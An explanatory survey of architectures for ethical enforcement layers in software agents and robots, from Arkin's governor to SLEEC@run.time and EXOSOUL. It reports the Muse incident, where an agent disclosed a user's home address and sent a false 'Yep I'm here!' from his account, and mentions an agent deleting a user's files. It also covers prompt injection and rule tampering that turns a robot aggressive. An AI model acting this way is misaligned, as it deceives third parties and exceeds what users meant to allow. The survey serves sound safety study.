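# Architectures for embedding ethical constraints in software agents that act on behalf of users

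## What does it mean to put an ethical layer between a user and an agent?

An agent is software that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions itself. Companies now offer the public agents that act in their user's name to write messages, book tables, and buy and sell things. These agents run on the same large language models as chatbots, but Sataua (2026) explains in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* that they work in a loop and can act while the user is looking elsewhere. On each pass, the model picks an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which uses it to choose the next action.

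An ethical layer is a component, separate from the agent's decision-making, that checks the agent's actions against a policy (a set of ethical or privacy rules) and can intervene. The idea predates today's agents. By 2019, computer scientists were already designing software to protect a person's privacy and moral preferences in dealings with digital systems.

### A keyboard sale in Toronto

A small sale in September 2026 shows what such a layer has to deal with. On 8 September Meta released Muse, an agent that can send emails, sell a car and book travel on its own. Katie Paul reported for Reuters that Meta launched it despite internal concerns about how the technology handled sensitive personal data. Later that month Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse deal with the buyers as an experiment. He went into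 it "like a guinea pig", according to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

Meta's agent Muse accepted a Marketplace buyer's offer, gave the buyer the home address of its user, Robb, and arranged a pickup (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*). The timings below come from Muse's own report to Robb. The buyer reached the building at around 9:15 pm and messaged several times, but nobody came down. At 9:27 a reply went out from Robb's account saying "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not there. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating, after which Muse sent an apology, again from Robb's account. Robb says he learned of all this only late that night, and he also thought the price was too low.

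The accounts differ on what Robb had authorised. David Singleton of the Muse team wrote on X that he had contacted Robb, and that Meta had looked into previous similar reports and consistently found Muse following direct instructions and correctly asking for permission. Robb replied that Muse had asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was already there. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out at the time that Singleton's remark did not establish what had happened in this case, and that Robb's screenshots could not show whether Muse had overstepped a permission or used one it already had.

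EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb had given Muse the building's address as a pickup location and had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, which let replies go out without a prompt each time. Robb said he learned, after going through the activity with Meta, that this permission covered a reply template containing the address. He had thought that permission to answer enquiries did not include approval for a buyer to come to his building. Singleton said that Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". According to Robb, Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

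The two sides now seem to agree that a permission existed but disagree about what it covered. It remains unclear whether the prompt's wording gave Robb fair notice. It is also unclear why Muse sent a message saying that Robb was at home, and permission to send replies does not obviously include permission to send false ones.

### The parts of the architecture

Robb is the user, the person the software acts for, and Muse is the agent. According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp US only* (2026), Muse runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud, with its own browser, and keeps running when the app is closed. Marketplace is the outside service, the system through which the agent's actions reach other people. Meta runs both Muse and Marketplace, but Muse also works on sites run by other companies. Amazon has blocked it from shopping on Amazon's site.

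The affected third party is the buyer, who had set no preference in Muse and made the trip for nothing. Other third parties are easier to overlook. Grantham-Philips notes that agents perform better the more they know about a user, and perhaps also about that user's friends, family and colleagues, who didn't choose the agent either.

The remaining part is the moment when an action takes effect. While the reply with the address was only a draft, it had harmed nobody and software could still delete it, but nobody could take it back once the buyer had read it. A layer meant to prevent harm, not just record it, must intercept the action before that moment. This matters more for some actions than for others. A seller can back out of an agreed price with some annoyance, but deleted files may be gone for good. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) recounts how an agent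 called OpenClaw deleted files from the Mac of Summer Yue, who works at Meta, after she had given it access to her email.

An earlier step is also irreversible: the agent's first intake of the user's data. In Sataua's article, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information gives the example of a credit card. An agent with access to the card can ingest all its past transactions at once, and a user who later withdraws access cannot take that data back. A layer can therefore also stand between the agent and the user's own records. Meta does something similar with passwords, according to a company statement relayed by Techlicious, a consumer technology site. The statement says Muse can log into a site or complete a purchase without the credentials ever being visible to the agent, which would prevent the agent from leaking them.

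### Three places for a constraint

Suppose the rule is that no buyer gets the home address until the seller has confirmed the visit. A designer can try to train the model to follow this rule, write it into the model's instructions, or put it in a separate layer.

In training, the developer uses examples and feedback to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model tends to treat home addresses with care. A well-trained model may also withhold information in situations for which nobody wrote a rule, such as when a buyer asks which floor the seller lives on. But training doesn't guarantee that the model will do so every time. The same request in slightly different words may get a different answer, and no one can inspect the parameters to confirm that they contain the rule. A model trained once for millions of people also doesn't account for Robb's particular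 wishes about pickups.

Instructions are text from the provider or the user that the model reads before it acts. Robb added one afterwards, when he told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first. Instructions are easy to add and take effect at once, and users can tailor them to their needs. But the model that writes the replies also has to interpret the instructions, along with everything else it reads, including the buyer's messages. If a buyer writes that the seller has already confirmed, the model might accept this as true. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an outsider deliberately writes text that the model mistakes for an instruction. The model will usually follow its real instructions, but nobody can guarantee that it always will.

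A separate layer sits outside the model, on the path its actions take to the outside world. It performs what computer scientists call runtime enforcement, which means observing a system while it runs and changing its behaviour to meet a policy. The simplest version is a deterministic check, ordinary code that gives the same answer for the same input. For example, the check might hold any outgoing message that contains the stored address unless the user has confirmed a visit by this buyer. Because the check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, it can guarantee that that exact text won't leave by this route without that confirmation, however persuasive the buyer is.

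The guarantee is narrow, though. It fails if the agent can send the information through another channel, such as an email account alongside the Marketplace chat. It also fails if the code does not recognise the information. For example, a search for a street name and number will let through "the grey tower opposite the station, buzzer 14". A guard model, a second AI model that judges whether the agent's planned action complies with the policy, would probably catch that phrase, but its judgement is again only likely to be correct.

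Even a layer that never fails will enforce a bad policy. On the most natural reading, this is what happened in the Muse case. If the standing permission did cover the template, the control worked as Meta had built it and Meta can truthfully report no breach, but the policy was not the one Robb thought he had set. He had given permission for "Marketplace messages", which included answering a question, disclosing an address, inviting a stranger over and vouching for his whereabouts. To Sood, it seems reasonable to let an agent answer messages about availability or haggle within a price range the seller has set, but giving out an address and deciding when someone comes to the door is a different kind of responsibility.

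Designers have good reason to combine training, instructions and a layer, since they fail in different ways. Training may cover unusual cases that the policy's author didn't anticipate, and the layer can stop clear violations that the model attempts despite its training.

### What a layer can do with an action

A layer has a handful of possible responses to an action that the agent proposes. For the reply with Robb's address they would be:

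- **Allow.** The message goes out as Muse wrote it.
- **Block.** The message does not go out, and the agent receives a refusal so that it can try something else.
- **Alter.** The layer strikes out the address and sends the rest, or puts a public meeting place in its stead.
- **Ask the user.** The message waits until Robb approves or rejects it.
- **Log.** The layer records the message, the recipient and the permission that covered it.

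Logging can be combined with any of the other mechanisms, but it doesn't prevent any action by itself. Techlicious reports Meta's claim that Muse keeps a full audit trail. Such a record lets the user and provider work out afterwards which permission an action relied on.

PPC Land reports that Muse asks the user before it sends an email or spends money. It sent the Marketplace reply without asking because Robb had already approved all messages of that type. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex, which can undermine safety. Muse therefore asks for approval only for more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them. Axios adds that a user can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Limiting Robb's permission to a single transaction would at least have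 prevented it from applying to the next buyer, although it would not by itself have distinguished a chat from a visit.

Asking also depends on the user answering. Robb was out, so a layer that held the message until he replied would have kept the address private but might have lost him the sale. The designer therefore has to choose what happens when the user doesn't respond. Blocking can also get in the user's way. A layer that stopped every message with a place name in it would protect the address but make the agent nearly useless for selling anything. This failure is called over-blocking, which means stopping or interrupting actions that the policy, rightly applied, would allow. Altering the message avoids the interruption, but it sends words in the user's name that the user has not seen, and a meeting place chosen by the software may not suit the seller.

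### Hard and soft ethics

Where the rules should come from is a separate question. The philosopher Luciano Floridi divided digital ethics into hard and soft ethics in 2018, and *The Challenge of Human Dignity in the Era of Autonomous Systems*, a position paper from the Exosoul research project, applies this division to software that decides on a person's behalf. Hard ethics makes or shapes the law and expresses values that a society holds collectively. For an agent, it amounts to the limits set by law, regulation and safety, which no user may switch off. Soft ethics concerns what one ought to do beyond existing rules, without going against them. It covers the choices left open within the limits, on which people legitimately differ.

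In the keyboard sale, the need for consent belongs to hard ethics. The paper's example of hard ethics is the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which requires a company to have a lawful ground, such as the person's consent, before it shares a home address. Canadian privacy law also relies heavily on consent. Robb could give or refuse consent, but no app setting could remove the requirement. Whether "Allow Always" would count as valid consent is a legal question, and a finding that Meta's own controls worked does not settle it.

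The choice of meeting place is a matter of soft ethics. One seller is happy for buyers to come to their home, while another would rather meet them in a café. Both choices are legal, and neither needs correcting. Each seller wants the agent to act on the preference they actually hold.

The paper argues for serving both hard and soft ethics because only hard ethics is already taken care of. Producers make sure their systems comply with it, as the law requires, but nobody is responsible for each user's own values. The system still has to make choices that involve those values, and when the user's preferences play no part, it follows the soft ethics its producer built in as a default. The paper gives the example of software that manages a queue on a first-come, first-served basis. This is fair and legal, but it prevents a user from giving up their place to an older woman. The developer has, probably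 without meaning to, put their own idea of fairness ahead of the user's wish to be kind.

Much the same could be said of a permission prompt. The paper argues that a choice between accepting and not accepting does not satisfy a person's freedom of choice. Its example is cookie banners, which the law requires so that people can express their wishes but which often offer only that choice. "Allow Always" is a similar setting, and it gave Robb no way to let Muse chat with buyers but not invite them. One objection is that finer choices take more of the user's attention, and people who already approve prompts by reflex are unlikely to write out their moral preferences. The paper relies on invented examples and has no experiment to show how many would. That is a serious gap, and it is one reason researchers are interested in layers that learn preferences instead of asking for them.

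A layer that enforced only hard ethics would treat the cautious seller and the easy-going one alike, and would pass on the address as soon as it had lawful consent. If the layer served only soft ethics, a user could switch off protections that exist for other people. The "Yep I'm here!" message is hard to place in either category. Small falsehoods between private individuals are seldom a legal matter, which would leave this one to the seller's conscience, but it left the buyer standing outside. The address raises a related problem, because Robb gave it to Muse for one purpose and it reached a particular stranger at a particular hour. The usual tool for that problem is contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the context it came from.

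### Who runs the layer

Somebody has to run the layer and set its policy, and there are three basic arrangements. In centralised enforcement, the agent's provider or a platform host does both. In user-side enforcement, the user, or software answering only to the user, does both. In shared enforcement, every party to an interaction checks each action for itself before it takes effect.

Muse is a clear example of centralised enforcement. Meta supplied the agent, ran the marketplace, designed the permission prompt and reviewed the complaint. Sentinel, the component that monitors Muse, is also Meta's. Under user-side enforcement, a program under Robb's control might have held back any message containing his address, whatever Meta's settings permitted. Under shared enforcement, the buyer would also have had a check, which might not have treated the pickup as agreed until Robb himself confirmed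 it.

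## How does a separate layer watch and correct an agent?

Roboticists built the first separate ethical layers because a robot's mistakes can injure people. They had to decide what such a layer should observe and whether it could only stop actions or also start them.

### Governors and simulators

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, credit Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech with the first working example, an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. The governor is a separate module between the software that plans an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It checks only planned actions that involve lethal force. One part turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and another compares these with prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war and the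 rules of engagement. If a prohibition applies, or if no rule requires the attack, the governor vetoes it. Otherwise it looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is likely to destroy the target with the least damage to anything else.

Arkin's group tested the governor on a simulated unmanned aircraft. In one scenario, enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral at a cemetery inside an approved kill zone. The aircraft's controller ordered an attack, and the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a bomb release point that spared both buildings, although the bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi. The scenarios supplied correct information about everything on the ground, so they tested how the governor applied its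 rules but not whether a real aircraft would recognise a cemetery. Dennis and Fisher point out that the designers called accurate identification of targets a "major assumption" of the work.

A veto is enough only when doing nothing is harmless, which is not the case when a robot sees a person walking towards a hole. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a layer built for such cases. The robot's controller lists a few possible next actions. The layer simulates each one, predicts where the robot and the person would end up, and scores the outcome. It then makes the robot take the highest-scoring action if its score exceeds the next best by at least 0.2. The cycle repeats about once a second.

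Vanderelst and Winfield tested the layer on a small humanoid robot in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres, with a second robot in the role of the human. One of two marked locations counted as dangerous. The score for the human's safety was 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))), where d is the predicted final distance in metres between the human and the dangerous location. This gives less than 0.1 at the location and more than 0.9 at a distance of half a metre. The ethical rules came from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety before obedience and obedience before the robot's own safety. If the human's predicted score was 0.75 or lower, which corresponds to ending up within about 36 centimetres of the danger, only that score counted. Above 0.75, the result depended on whether the robot had followed its orders and on how safe the robot itself would be.

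The robot behaved as intended in four experiments. It gave up its own goal when that goal lay at the dangerous location, but it went there if the "human" ordered it to. When the human walked towards the danger, the robot cut across the human's path, even though this took it closer to the danger than the human got. It did the same when it had been ordered to go elsewhere, and carried out the order once the human had stopped. These situations are very simple. Winfield describes on Robohub how an earlier version of the robot, with two humans to save instead of one, dithered between them in one run and rescued neither.

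Simulation also works only for harms that a simulator can represent. Vanderelst and Winfield thought that the model of the human was potentially the most challenging part of their layer, and in these experiments it assumed only that a person walks in a straight line and likes to have their orders followed. Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation can establish risks to a person's free will, and they think it unlikely to reveal privacy risks within small groups such as families and health workers. An agent that answers messages for its user will face such privacy risks far more often than physical hazards such as a hole in the floor.

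### Ethical reasoning inside the agent

Vanderelst and Winfield kept their layer separate for engineering reasons, although they suspect that people make ethical decisions with the same mental processes as any other decision. A separate layer can check each action just before it happens, and engineers can examine it without examining the whole robot.

Ethics can instead be part of how the agent chooses its plans. Alves, Dennis and Fisher, in *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, distinguish governor-style systems, where one module constrains the rest, from "global" systems, where ethical reasoning is part of every decision. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues had earlier moved some way towards the global kind with ETHAN, a system they tried out on unmanned aircraft. In normal flight, an aircraft follows procedures that its developers have already tested. In an emergency,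 it may need a planner to produce a new plan, and nobody can test every possible plan in advance. In ETHAN, each new plan therefore comes with a list of the principles it would break, such as "do not collide with people" or the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for aircraft. The agent ranks the plans according to an ethical policy for that situation and picks the one with the least serious violations, so it can break a traffic rule to save a life.

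For their main test, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used model checking, a mathematical method in which a program works through all the states that a system can reach. They verified that whenever the agent chose a plan that broke a principle, every other available plan was worse, which no number of test flights could have established. The result still depends on the lists. If the planner fails to detect that a plan endangers people, the agent will rank the plan as harmless.

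Proof is possible for both designs, so it doesn't settle the choice between them. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied model checking to the earlier simulating robot as well, after turning its scores into logical comparisons of how bad an outcome was and who suffered it.

Developers can replace an agent's planner without changing the separate layer. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) makes this point about a separate reasoner that assesses suggested actions before the system executes them. The design works the same way whether the suggestions come from logical rules or a neural network. However, a separate layer may receive only the plan the planner chose, whereas an agent that reasons about ethics while it plans can compare all its options.

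Later designs try to get both advantages. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues keep the ethical reasoning in a separate layer but want it to suggest better actions as well as veto bad ones. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a similar robot. When a person seems to be heading for danger, a planner module suggests points where the robot could intercept them, and software then compares the options in pairs under each of Asimov's laws.

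### A layer with harmful goals

Vanderelst and Winfield also raised an awkward objection to their own design in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018). In the paper's experiments, the same kind of robot helps a "human" choose between two buttons. Only the robot knows which button brings a reward. The layer scores each predicted outcome by how far the human and the robot would end up from the wrong button. In the ethical version, only the human's score counts, so the robot waves and points whenever the human heads for the wrong button and otherwise does nothing.

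Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code. When they used the robot's own score in place of the human's, the robot became competitive, going straight for the right button and getting in the human's way. When they put a minus sign in front of the human's score, it became aggressive. It directed the human away from the right button, and stayed still if the human was already making a mistake. A robot needs to predict what people will do to help them, and it can use the same predictions to harm them.

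They worried that a dishonest manufacturer might build in subtler versions of this behaviour to exploit vulnerable customers, or that a user or support engineer might choose harmful settings by mistake or on purpose. Hackers worried them most. A small number of rules control an explicitly ethical robot's behaviour, so someone who could change those rules across a fleet of driverless cars could use the cars as weapons. Hard-coding the rules would stop users from changing them, and encryption or a check with a secure server would hinder hackers, but determined attackers could steal the keys. They concluded that the risks raise "serious doubts over the wisdom of embedding ethical decision making" in safety-critical robots.

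Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) took a milder position in a preprint with the same title, which still advocated ethical robots and asked for legislation to prevent misuse. If the rules fail the server's check, the robot shuts down in the preprint's design but carries on without explicit ethics in the published one. An attacker who could not forge the rules could therefore still remove the published design's protection by breaking the check.

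Later work by Bremner, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield partly addresses the risk of tampering. If a layer is transparent and verifiable, it is easier to detect that someone has changed a line of its code, but only if someone inspects the software that is actually running. A proof that a robot obeys its rules also doesn't make the robot safe if the rules are malicious.

The objection is also weaker when the layer has less power. The aggressive robot could mislead people because its layer could choose actions and impose them. A governor that can only veto actions could not point anyone to the wrong button. Someone who took control of it could still make it let bad actions through or block good ones, including a call for help, but the harmful action would have to come from outside the governor.

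Leaving out the layer would not remove the dangerous ability, either. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers can also attack robots without explicit ethics, and argue only that such robots are much harder to turn into weapons. That difference is probably smaller for agents built on large language models, which can already predict a good deal about what a person wants, with or without a layer. The advice to hard-code everything suits hard ethics but leaves users no room for their own choices in soft ethics.

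### Rules with exceptions

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules are meant to be more specific than Asimov's laws, which are too general to tell a robot what to do when a visitor asks to see a patient's file. The method for writing them comes from a 2022 paper by Townsend and colleagues. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) describe SLEEC@run.time, a layer they built to enforce such rules while a robot is at work. Their example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre for patients with diabetes. It guides their exercises, reminds them to eat, keeps them to their diet, receives heart rate and glucose data from their smartwatches, and calls staff when something is wrong.

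To write a set of rules, a team begins with general principles such as privacy and autonomy, then goes through the robot's abilities to find where each one bears on a principle. The team writes a basic rule for each of these points and discusses it with experts and the people affected, adding exceptions until nobody raises a new concern. The team also has to turn the principles into conditions the robot can detect. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes how the stakeholders of an assistive robot called ALMI turned principles such as human autonomy into checks for a lack of human assent. The paper concludes that a compliant agent is infeasible if the team cannot find a stable combination of abilities and rules. For the rehabilitation robot, De Sanctis and colleagues ended up with nine rules.

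Each rule has the form "if this condition holds, do this, unless another condition holds, in which case do something else". A rule can have any number of exceptions, including none. Each obligation must be something the robot can do. A rule may apply only in certain situations, such as mealtimes, and an obligation may have a delay or a deadline, with an alternative action if the robot misses the deadline.

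Rule S3 applies at any time. If a person asks for the user's training or medical data, the robot shares the data, unless the user did not consent or the person has no authorisation to see that data, in which case the robot withholds it and explains why. There are four possible situations once somebody has asked:

| Has the user consented? | Is the person authorised? | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
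| Yes | Yes | Share the data |
| Yes | No | Withhold the data and explain why |
| No | Yes | Withhold the data and explain why |
| No | No | Withhold the data and explain why |

Because the exception contains an "or", the robot refuses if even one condition is missing. It will not show a patient's results to a doctor with full access rights if the patient has not agreed, or to a visiting friend who is not authorised, even if the patient is willing to share them.

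Rule S3 applies only when somebody asks, so it would not stop a robot from mentioning a patient's glucose level to a visitor who had only said hello. A governor that examined every outgoing message could catch this, because the robot's action triggers the check, whether or not anyone made a request.

Consent is also either true or false here, so a permission as broad as the one Robb gave Muse would count as consent, whatever he believed it covered. The explanation can also reveal information, because a stranger who is told that the patient has not consented learns that a record exists.

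### The control loop and its map of situations

SLEEC@run.time wraps the robot in a loop with four steps: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. When an unauthorised visitor asks for a patient's medical data, for example, the Monitor component translates what the robot has perceived into the yes-or-no conditions in the rules, in this case that someone has asked for the data and that this person is not authorised. Some of these translations depend on the designers' judgement. For a rule about the training room, they decided that "too warm" means 26 °C or more.

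The Enforcer component analyses and plans. It passes the changed conditions to a program that contains the rules, and gets back the obligations to withhold the data and explain why. The Executor component turns these obligations into tasks the robot can perform and sends them to the behaviour manager, the software that schedules everything the robot does. The new tasks override whatever the robot had planned, once it can safely switch tasks.

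Arkin's governor holds an action back until it has passed the check, whereas SLEEC@run.time responds to the situation and corrects the robot's behaviour. A slightly late correction is still useful for most of what a care robot does, but it is useless once the robot has disclosed information.

De Sanctis and colleagues describe the purpose of the loop with what they call an ethics state space, a map of all the ethically relevant situations the robot can be in. It has three regions:

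- **Ethics-respectful.** No rule is triggered, and the robot can go about its work.
- **Ethics-critical.** The conditions of at least one rule hold, and the robot's behaviour may be unacceptable unless it acts. It can still return to the respectful region by meeting its obligations.
- **Ethics-disregarding.** The robot's behaviour is unacceptable and there is no way back.

The visitor's request puts the robot in the critical region, and refusing with an explanation takes it out. The word "critical" overstates how serious some of these situations are. For example, when a patient is ready for lunch, a rule about serving the meal applies, and the robot is in an ethics-critical state until the food arrives.

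A robot can enter the disregarding region because it has no rules, because its rules do not cover some principle or ability, or because it fails to carry out an obligation. Gaps in the rules are difficult to detect from inside the system. De Sanctis and colleagues assume that the rules are complete, so they place the robot in the respectful region whenever no rule is triggered. But if a necessary rule is missing, no rule may be triggered either, and the Enforcer would do nothing and produce the same logs as if the robot were in the respectful region.

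### How the order of exceptions can hide an urgent one

To run the rules, De Sanctis and colleagues translate them into an abstract state machine, a mathematical model of a program as a set of "if this holds, make these changes" instructions. Take a rule with a condition C0 and obligation O0, followed by an exception C1 with obligation O1 and another exception C2 with obligation O2. Its translation is:

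- if C0 holds and C1 does not, do O0;
- if C0 and C1 hold and C2 does not, do O1;
- if C0, C1 and C2 all hold, do O2.

At most one of these lines can apply at a time, so a rule never produces two competing answers. All the rules run in parallel, and the model can include statements that must always be true, for example that the robot never has to open and close the door at once. A rule's scope becomes an extra part of its first condition. The designers check this model with random simulations and other tools, then run the same model on the robot, which avoids the errors a programmer could introduce by rewriting the rules in another language. An administrator can also replace the rules while the robot is running, which is convenient but makes the upload function the obvious target for anyone who wants to do what Vanderelst and Winfield did with their minus sign.

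The three lines leave C2 without any effect when C1 is false. In rule S2, which applies during training, this has uncomfortable results. If the user is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after one minute. If the user did fewer repetitions than expected, it encourages them instead. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they would like to continue. If the user has physical problems from the exercises, it tells them that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse. With the user not exercising, the translated rule gives these obligations:

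| Fewer repetitions than expected? | Already encouraged? | Physical problems? | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Show the next exercise after one minute |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Encourage the user |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask the user on the screen |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |

A patient who finishes all the repetitions but hurts a knee on the last one sees the next exercise a minute later. A patient who stops early because of pain first gets encouragement. Only one of the four combinations in which the patient has a physical problem leads to a call for the nurse.

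Rule S5, about mealtimes, has the same structure. If a patient who should be eating is at risk of hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, the robot alerts a nurse because of that risk only if the patient is in REM sleep. If the patient is in another stage of sleep, the robot tries to wake them gently and alerts the nurse only if they have not woken within five minutes.

De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order in rule S2 so that the robot responds in proportion and tells a passing lack of motivation from a real physical problem before it interrupts the session. They say the robot's ordinary mission software should handle severe problems, outside the SLEEC rules. That division is sensible if somebody has written the emergency procedure. But tasks from the Enforcer override those the robot had already planned, so the designers would also have to make sure that an instruction to encourage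 the patient does not override the emergency response.

The problem arises partly because "unless" is ambiguous. The translation follows a logical analysis by Troquard and colleagues, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), in which each exception modifies only the one before it. A footnote in that paper mentions another way to place the brackets, so that each exception modifies everything before it. On that reading, a physical problem alone would presumably stop the session. De Sanctis and colleagues explain in words that the last exception takes priority over the others, and a nurse who had read only that explanation might well expect the alert to prevail.

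Some rules work well as a chain of exceptions. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) includes one for a healthcare robot that opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. In that case the robot explains why it can't, unless the user is also highly distressed, when it opens them anyway. The robot only needs to consider distress when the user is undressed, because otherwise it would open the curtains regardless. The paper rewrites such rules as explicit "if, then, else" instructions, which avoids the ambiguity of "unless" and at least lets a reader see which exception depends on which.

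The designers would need a separate rule for physical problems, and would have to add "and has no physical problems" to the first condition of rule S2. Without that addition, the robot might have to suspend the session and show the next exercise at the same time. Moving the physical problem to the front of the chain in S2 would not help, because too few repetitions would then count as an exception to the physical problem, and a patient who had stopped early in pain would again get encouragement.

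### What the tests measured

De Sanctis and colleagues evaluated the rules and the software separately. For the rules, they interviewed four experts one after another and made changes along the way. They chose the experts, all researchers in computer science and related areas who had published on SLEEC methods, because they were easy to reach. These experts could judge whether the rules made sense as rules, but the interviews did not include the nurses who would answer the robot's alerts or the patients who would live with it.

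The experts found the rules generally clear and correct, but they also improved them. One suggested a new rule for users who complain of tiredness during an exercise. The rule for starting a session also changed. If the room is too warm and the user prefers privacy, the robot now asks before leaving the door open.

The experts disagreed about how to classify the exception to rule S3. The team had first listed it as a protection of the patient's autonomy, and two of the experts agreed. Another argued that withholding data without consent is a legal requirement, and the team adopted this view. The classification does not change what the robot does, but it affects who may change the rule. A legal requirement belongs to hard ethics and the patient may not switch it off, whereas a patient might reasonably want to relax a rule that exists only to serve their own autonomy.

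To test the software, the team generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions in the nine rules, and worked out from the rules which obligations should follow. A test program on a small wheeled robot stood in for the care robot's sensors and motors, while the layer ran on a separate computer. The layer produced the expected obligations in all 750 cases.

It was also fast enough that a patient would not notice the delay. After conditions changed, the obligation reached the robot in 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104. The Enforcer accounted for 43.6 milliseconds of the average, of which the program containing the rules needed only 1.68. De Sanctis and colleagues think the rest of the Enforcer's time probably went on work such as updating its records and setting up the call to that program.

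To test how the layer performs with more rules, the team ran 50 test cases on each of 110 synthetic rule sets. The smallest set had 10 rules with two clauses each (the basic rule and one exception), and the largest had 60 rules with 20 clauses each. The rule program's running time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, so doubling the clauses roughly quadrupled it. The time stayed below 300 milliseconds for around half of the sets. A set about the size of Autocar, a published example with 39 rules, took 15 milliseconds. De Sanctis and colleagues consider much larger sets unlikely in practice. That seems right for a robot with a few duties, but it is less certain for an agent that shops, writes and makes bookings on dozens of services.

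Finally, they ran rule S2 on ARI, a real humanoid robot. ARI displayed an exercise and, when the rule's conditions were met, used its screen to ask the user how to continue. The prototype cannot yet handle time limits, so the demonstration left out the rule's one-minute rest.

The 750 matches are good evidence that the software does what the rules require. De Sanctis and colleagues also say the result shows that the layer effectively enforces ethical principles, which is true only to the extent that the rules capture those principles. The expected answers came from the same rules, so no case could fail because a rule was missing, such as one against volunteering medical data. For example, if a patient in pain had stopped early and had not yet been encouraged, the expected answer was to encourage them, and the layer passed by doing so. The tests also could not catch a robot that mistakes a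 visitor for a doctor, because the test program supplied every condition directly. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not capture every ethically relevant situation.

Other tools examine the rules themselves. The ALMI researchers translate theirs into a formal language and use a model checker to look for conflicts, where no robot could always obey both rules, and redundancies, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that can also test whether a set of rules is too restrictive, because it prevents something the robot ought to be able to do, or insufficient, because a robot could follow every rule and still do something undesirable. For these last two checks, somebody first has to write down the desirable or undesirable behaviour. The tool could expose the problem in rule S2 before any patient met the robot, but only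 if someone, such as a physiotherapist, thought to list "the robot urges an injured patient to continue".

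## How can the layer learn what its user considers right?

A design team like the one that wrote the rehabilitation robot's nine rules can work out what the law on consent requires, but it can't know whether a particular seller would rather meet buyers at home or in a café. Few users will write their own rules. Some designers let users pick a ready-made "constitution" of principles for their agent, while others have tried to infer a person's soft ethics from their answers and past choices.

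### A software exoskeleton

The most ambitious of these efforts is EXOSOUL, a research project at the University of L'Aquila in Italy. In *A Software Exoskeleton to Protect and Support Citizen's Ethics and Privacy*, Autili, Di Ruscio and colleagues (2019) proposed giving each person a "software exoskeleton" that mediates their dealings with digital systems. It would block or adapt any interaction that goes against the person's ethical and privacy preferences.

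According to the University of L'Aquila's project website, the exoskeleton would intercept two kinds of interaction. The first is the exchange of personal data, especially with mobile apps. The exoskeleton would turn the data into "active data", which carry their own software to control how others use, share and destroy them. For example, a seller's home address might delete itself once the buyer had collected the keyboard. The second is the behaviour of autonomous machines such as self-driving cars. An "ethical actuator" would sit between the software that makes decisions and the hardware that carries them out. Arkin put his governor in the same place, but the ethical actuator would apply the user's own policy.

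Both ideas need the cooperation of other companies. A company that can read an address can usually also copy it, whatever software accompanies the address, and a carmaker would have to give the ethical actuator access to the car's internal commands. The project proposes to publish technical requirements for producers and let users deal only with systems that meet them. It also argues that producers would gain, because responsibility would shift to the users whose ethics the system followed.

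Nobody has yet built the whole exoskeleton. In *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity*, a research roadmap from December 2024, Autili, De Sanctis and colleagues wrote that the project had started over ten years earlier, and still described the exoskeleton as a goal. De Sanctis later developed the SLEEC layer for the rehabilitation robot, but that layer enforces a team's rules and does not learn an individual's. The project's work on learning preferences has mainly produced two questionnaires and a formal model of the answers.

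### Profiles from personality tests

In EXOSOUL's plan for learning preferences, a new user first fills in a questionnaire, which places them in one of a few broad default profiles. Later, when an app or website raises an ethical question, such as whether it may read the user's contacts, a proxy program passes the question to an inference engine that consults the profile. The proxy fills in the relevant form or acts on the answer, and the user confirms the choice. The user's feedback gradually turns the default profile into a personal one.

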